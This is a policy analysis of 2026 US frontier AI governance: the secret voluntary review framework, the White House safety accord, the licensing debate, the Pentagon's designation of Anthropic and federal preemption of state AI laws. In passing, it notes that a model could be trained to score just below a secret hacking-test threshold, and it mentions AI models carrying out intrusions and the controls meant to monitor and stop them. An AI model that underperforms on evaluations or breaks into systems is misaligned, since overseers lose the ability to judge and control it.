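The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on August 1, but did not release the text. The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's open models because their developers would not volunteer. The exclusion seems harder to justify for American developers, who could not recall an open model the way Anthropic recalled Fable.

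The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority behind the program. It sued on September 1, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government refused to release the records on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another was a draft of the June order that discussed legal authorities.

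The government withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, material that another statute keeps secret, and internal deliberations and legal advice. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is much harder to see how a hostile government would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can object.

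In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know about the framework, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would end work like that of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

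### The White House accord

On September 29, after AI models had carried out intrusions over the summer, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an agreement with six of them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is part of SpaceX.

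The accord is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company agreed to four steps:

- controls that monitor its models and keep them from breaking into other systems
- internal staff with enough authority to make those controls work and fix problems
- an independent outside auditor to assess the controls
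- an independent committee of its board to review the auditors' reports and oversee repairs

*多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster 央广网, adds that companies should pay particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and will meet regularly to develop industry standards.

The auditors are the most promising part, since California's legislators removed audits from SB 53. But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four steps gives the government access to a model or a say in its release. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken some of these steps or promised to.

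Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a set of voluntary commitments, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. The White House announced no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which often acts against companies that break public promises.

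State law could make some of the promises enforceable. If OpenAI wrote the accord's controls into its frontier AI framework, for example, SB 53 would require it to follow them, and California's Attorney General could seek a fine if it failed to. The signatories also left room for federal rules, writing that it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

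Writers who agree on little else have called the result a license. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Its reason is that the government was now deciding what standards models had to meet, who could use them early and when companies could release them to the public. In its view, the export controls on Anthropic were a threat to every other developer. Adam Conner wrote both that article and the one in Lawfare, so the two should count as one opinion.

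Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes formal licensing but considers this arrangement worse. He argues that the Food and Drug Administration, though slow and open to political pressure, has to decide on technical grounds within limits set by Congress and let companies appeal. *What Should Be Done*, a June 26, 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, described the system as "de facto involuntary licensing". Its main objection was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called it a "shadow AI policy" of company-by-company interventions.

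These critics also worry about favoritism. Conner imagines the government treating the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. He offers no evidence that officials have done either, but because the rules and the partners' names are secret, the public might never find out if they did.

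Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* describes the order's review program as expressly voluntary and not a preclearance regime. The Congressional Research Service says the program stops short of formal licensing, and warns that developers could decline to take part or that officials could define covered models too narrowly. According to Just Security's essay, courts would quickly block a real permit system because the order cites no statute that could support one. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) faults the order for not making review mandatory.

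The critics also have less evidence than their language suggests. Most of it comes from two episodes in June, before the framework existed. Londoño argues that companies refusing the tests will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic had not refused. The company says it worked with the government for weeks before Fable's launch to test the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department still restricted the model, based on a report from outside that process.

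The administration did not formally create a license. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking any published rule. But a company that expects an export directive within days of an unapproved launch will usually ask for approval first, much as it would under a licensing law. A license gives its holder some security, because the agency can withdraw it only on certain grounds, but Anthropic's cooperation before launch gave it no protection afterwards.

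### What a statute could add

When a government requires permission to publish, American courts generally expect it to set clear standards, decide promptly, justify any refusal and allow judicial review. The table compares a license designed that way with what happened in June.

| Feature | Well-designed statutory license | Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published in advance | None published | None published |
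| Deadline | Set by law | None published; 19 days from withdrawal to return | None published; 12 days from limited release to approval |
| Reasons | Written, with secrets removed | A letter without details, then verbal evidence | None published |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a court | Private talks with the White House | None; OpenAI agreed to the request |
| Equal treatment | The same test for comparable models | GPT-5.5 stayed available, though Anthropic said it could find the same flaws | Impossible to judge without criteria |

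A statute would not guarantee any of this, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework left most of it out. The informal process was also quick. The bill that Romney and his colleagues introduced in December 2024 allowed 90 days for a first review, far longer than either company waited in June. Speed is an advantage in an emergency, when officials may have to act on a danger that no rule covers.

But these cases were quick partly because both companies gave way. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and negotiated. If it had sued, the 2018 export control statute would have limited its options, because it exempts most such decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the directive violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, and its models might have stayed off the market during the case. OpenAI had even less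 to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

Of the items in the table, equal treatment probably matters most for competition among developers. If two companies have equally capable models and the government asks only one of them to wait 12 days, the other can sign up customers in the meantime. The company that waits cannot show that officials treated it unfairly, because no published test compares the models.

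In a June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner and Londoño also want Congress to write such a process. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would forbid most improvised restrictions based on imminent catastrophe.

### The Pentagon's supply chain risk label

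Anthropic's dispute with the administration had begun months before the export controls. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics*, the label kept Anthropic's technology out of Defense Department contracts, and Trump told all federal agencies to phase out the company's products. The administration also threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified military work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

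The label is a designation, but it works in almost the opposite way to designations under the Dodd-Frank Act. It cut off business without adding a safety duty or a supervisor, and Inkstick describes the tool behind it as designed for foreign threats. A developer could escape the label by accepting the government's contract terms, without making its models any safer.

Anthropic sued, arguing that the designation was retaliation. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge had concluded by mid-June that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The Center for American Progress wrote in August that the administration was still fighting for it in federal court.

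The dispute also made the June directive harder to interpret. The Brennan Center reports that the restriction on Fable raised questions about whether the Pentagon's quarrel had played a part, and that the administration's allies denied it had. Written reasons would have helped both Anthropic and the government, because officials with a genuine security concern could have pointed to them.

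## Federal preemption and industry pressure

While California, New York and Illinois were writing frontier AI laws, the Trump administration and many technology companies wanted federal law to displace them. Every frontier safety statute enacted by December 2026 was a state law, so if Congress displaced those laws and put little in their place, the largest developers would have fewer duties than before.

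Congress can preempt state law with a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling stops states from adding to the federal rules. A floor sets a national minimum and lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years. Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state could in principle have kept its AI laws by giving up the funds. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

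The House version contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. SB 53 was still in California's legislature, and New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act. Both states could still have enacted their bills, but they could not have enforced most of the provisions until 2035.

### The December 2025 order

Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executive order he signed on December 11, 2025, argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow American companies in a race with adversaries. A president cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

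- The Attorney General would set up a task force within 30 days whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, by March 11, 2026.
- States on the list would lose the part of their federal broadband money that does not pay for building networks. Agencies would also consider giving other grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
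- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that displaced conflicting state laws.

The FCC plan was the most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are mostly disclosure laws. But the FCC regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, and a court would probably doubt that Congress had given it power over AI models. The FCC's deadline also depended on when the Commerce Department published its list, so a late list would delay the FCC too.

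The order suggests several arguments for the lawsuits. The one that best fits SB 53 is that a state violates the First Amendment by forcing a company to disclose certain information. Another is that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The task force could also argue that existing federal regulations displace a state law, though that would be hard to show for frontier safety because there were no such regulations.

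In the government's first known case, the Justice Department moved in April 2026 to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state AI law that Trump's order names. The department argued that the law denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect racial and other groups, while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not say whether the task force had brought the case, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

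In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case would much help a challenge to SB 53, which requires companies to publish safety plans but does not regulate what their models may produce.

### The three-year freeze in the June 2026 draft

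In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, paired preemption with federal duties. For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

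*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the effect on the three frontier laws in gentler terms. It says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would preempt a California law that requires developers of any size to summarize their training data. Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. Either way, a federal rule would override the state law. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rule and receive companies' confidential reports, but state legislatures could not strengthen it. The preemption would end after three years, to force Congress to return to the subject.

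The line between development and deployment is not always clear. The draft would have preserved state laws on activities that occur "upon or after" deployment, and SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a model. California could have argued that the draft did not preempt this requirement, however Trahan's office described it.

Safety groups liked much of the draft but objected to its preemption of state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall (Bullock 2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. His group had already started running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

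### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act followed in July and replaced the ban on regulating development with a narrower list of subjects. The House text deals with state law in four steps.

1. Section 9(a) lists the subjects closed to the states: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how they manage it, and reports of safety incidents.
2. Section 9(b) bars a state from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those subjects.
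3. Section 9(c) preserves laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' control over the AI that their own governments buy.
4. Section 9(d) defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size.

The last step creates a gap, because the bill's duties apply only above its compute threshold but section 9 would exempt every developer from state rules on these subjects. A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that was very good at designing viruses would have no federal duties, and California could not require it to publish a safety plan. The Under Secretary could widen the gap by raising the compute threshold, but could not lower the threshold.

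The word "new" also makes it unclear whether the bill would preempt existing state laws. California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, would no longer be a new obligation by the time Congress passed the bill. But the ban on enforcing as well as adopting rules suggests that the sponsors meant to displace existing laws too, and Trahan's office listed New York's among them. Congress could settle the question by defining "new" with a specific date.

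SB 53 would lose its requirements for frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risk. Its whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the subjects listed for preemption do not include protecting employees from dismissal. The RAISE Act would lose nearly everything, including registration, which section 9(a) explicitly lists. Its new office, DIGIT, could keep its staff but would have few duties left.

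A few other state powers might survive. Section 9(c) should protect California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI, because the suit relies on a law that applies to everyone. California could also refuse to buy AI from companies that do not allow audits. Section 9 does not mention orders to shut down a model, and the clause that makes section 8 the only route to an emergency order binds only federal officials. A state that let its governor issue shutdown orders, as Newsom's administration recommended in November, could therefore argue that the bill does not preempt that power. Developers would reply that the power conflicts with the federal procedure.

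The timing would favor companies. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so state rules could lapse months before the federal ones began. One supporter of the bill, quoted in a press release republished by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the replacements were ready. Section 9 also has no end date, whereas the freeze in the June draft would have ended after three years.

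### A federal floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan summarized a revision of the bill that would replace this ceiling with what she called "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not been published by the end of the month.

How much state law is preempted will depend largely on whether the text tells courts to compare individual provisions or whole laws. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while the July bill gives them 72 hours. Comparing individual provisions would displace California's deadline but keep its whistleblower protections. Comparing whole laws might displace all of SB 53 or none of it.

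| Version | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, House text (2025) | Most of it unenforceable until 2035 | Same |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Nothing directly; risk of lawsuits, lost grants and an FCC standard | Same |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Federal rules replace its main duties for three years | Same |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 (July 2026) | Loses all its disclosure and reporting duties; probably keeps whistleblower protections | Loses nearly everything, including registration |
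| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Keeps whatever is more protective than federal law | Same |

Companies would gain much less from a federal floor than from a federal ceiling, because they would still have to meet the strictest state's rules. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, which is the main argument for a ceiling.

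The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About 94 percent of the savings was extra tax revenue that the group's economist expected from faster adoption of AI. The same study counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, covering every kind of use. Broadband Breakfast notes that the savings depend on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also has little relevance to frontier laws, which apply to a handful of companies and are largely copies of one another.

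### What the companies asked for

OpenAI changed its position the most. Altman called for a licensing agency in 2023. In August 2024 the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener to oppose SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set rules for frontier AI. In its March 2025 proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and warned repeatedly about competition from China.

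Google also asked for a single national approach to frontier models in its comments on the same plan. Meta's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it would discourage developers from publishing model weights, a practice then central to Meta's business strategy.

Anthropic was more willing to accept state rules, but it sought changes to them. After legislators made many of the amendments it requested to SB 1047, it told Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, and the company supported SB 53 that September. In Illinois, its concerns led to late changes to SB 315. In June 2026, while two of its models were off the market, it backed a statutory power to block unsafe models.

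Anthropic also stands to gain from such laws, since a company that already publishes a safety framework pays less to comply than a competitor that has to write one. But its record makes it hard to identify a single industry position, though all four companies signed the White House accord in September 2026.

According to federal disclosure reports, OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that covered everything it lobbied on. The reports do not include state lobbying, so they omit spending in Sacramento, where legislators made the best-documented cuts.

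### Money in the 2026 election

Campaign money came later and in larger amounts. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Those focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on federal races by November 6, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by the head of the Higher Ground Institute. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. These totals exclude state races, so they leave out spending by the super PAC that Meta set up in 2025 to back friendly state candidates.

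The main industry network, Leading the Future, wanted a single federal law that would preempt state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counts, including a Senate race in South Carolina, and ended with more than $20 million unspent.

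On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a network that backed candidates of both parties who favored binding rules for frontier developers. The Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. One winner was Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will represent San Francisco in the House.

Two more groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against ten candidates they saw as too close to the industry. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave, and the same caution applies to the industry's defeats.

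AI probably mattered more to the election as an issue than as a source of campaign money, but observers disagree on how much the issue mattered. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed part of the Democrats' success to anxiety about AI. But according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim 2026), AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local contests. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, but such votes are often about electricity bills and land, so they are weak evidence that people want audits of frontier models.

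### Whether pressure explains the cuts

The strongest evidence that lobbying weakened a bill is for SB 53, because legislative staff recorded the amendments that narrowed it as responses to opposition. The evidence from Illinois is also fairly direct, but companies were not the only ones who wanted changes, and the bill kept its audit requirement.

The influence of industry and federal pressure is harder to judge in New York. Hochul signed the RAISE Act, with its agreed rewrite, eight days after Trump's order. Companies had wanted a milder bill, but matching California's law also weakened the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, and Hochul had her own objections to the original wording. No public evidence shows which of these reasons was decisive. The evidence that lobbying caused the federal retreat from licensing in 2024 is mostly that lobbyists were active at the time.

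Fear of losing to China explains some of this history. It was prominent in Trump's case for preemption and in the campaign against federal licenses. But it cannot explain why California stopped requiring companies to report thefts of model weights in which no one was hurt, because a legislator worried about China would want to know about such a theft at once.

Uncertainty about the danger better explains some choices. Lawmakers who did not know how to test a model had good reason to prefer disclosure to fixed standards, but no such reason to drop audits, which would have given them more information. Uncertainty also helps explain why federal proposals became stronger in 2026. Bullock dates a marked change in the administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Several bills with emergency powers appeared around the time of that summer's intrusions or after them.

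Public opinion could explain the timing of the latest changes but not of the earlier ones. Legislators made the big cuts to state bills in 2025, before the intrusions and the election. Trahan moved to a federal floor only after voters gave her party control of Congress, but safety groups had been pressing her to change the preemption language since June, and their pressure seems to have worked too.

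Technology companies were good at getting particular duties removed from state bills when few people outside the legislature were watching, but they failed to win federal preemption, a far more public fight. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also failed to persuade Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026.

### Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) notes that the majority will be able to investigate the administration and block its nominees.

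The morning after the election, Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats then seemed likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto.

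Democrats will chair every committee that handles these bills. In the House, a Democrat will replace Brett Guthrie of Kentucky as chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the FRONTIER Act, and a Democrat will also replace Obernolte as chair of the research and technology subcommittee. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as its chair.
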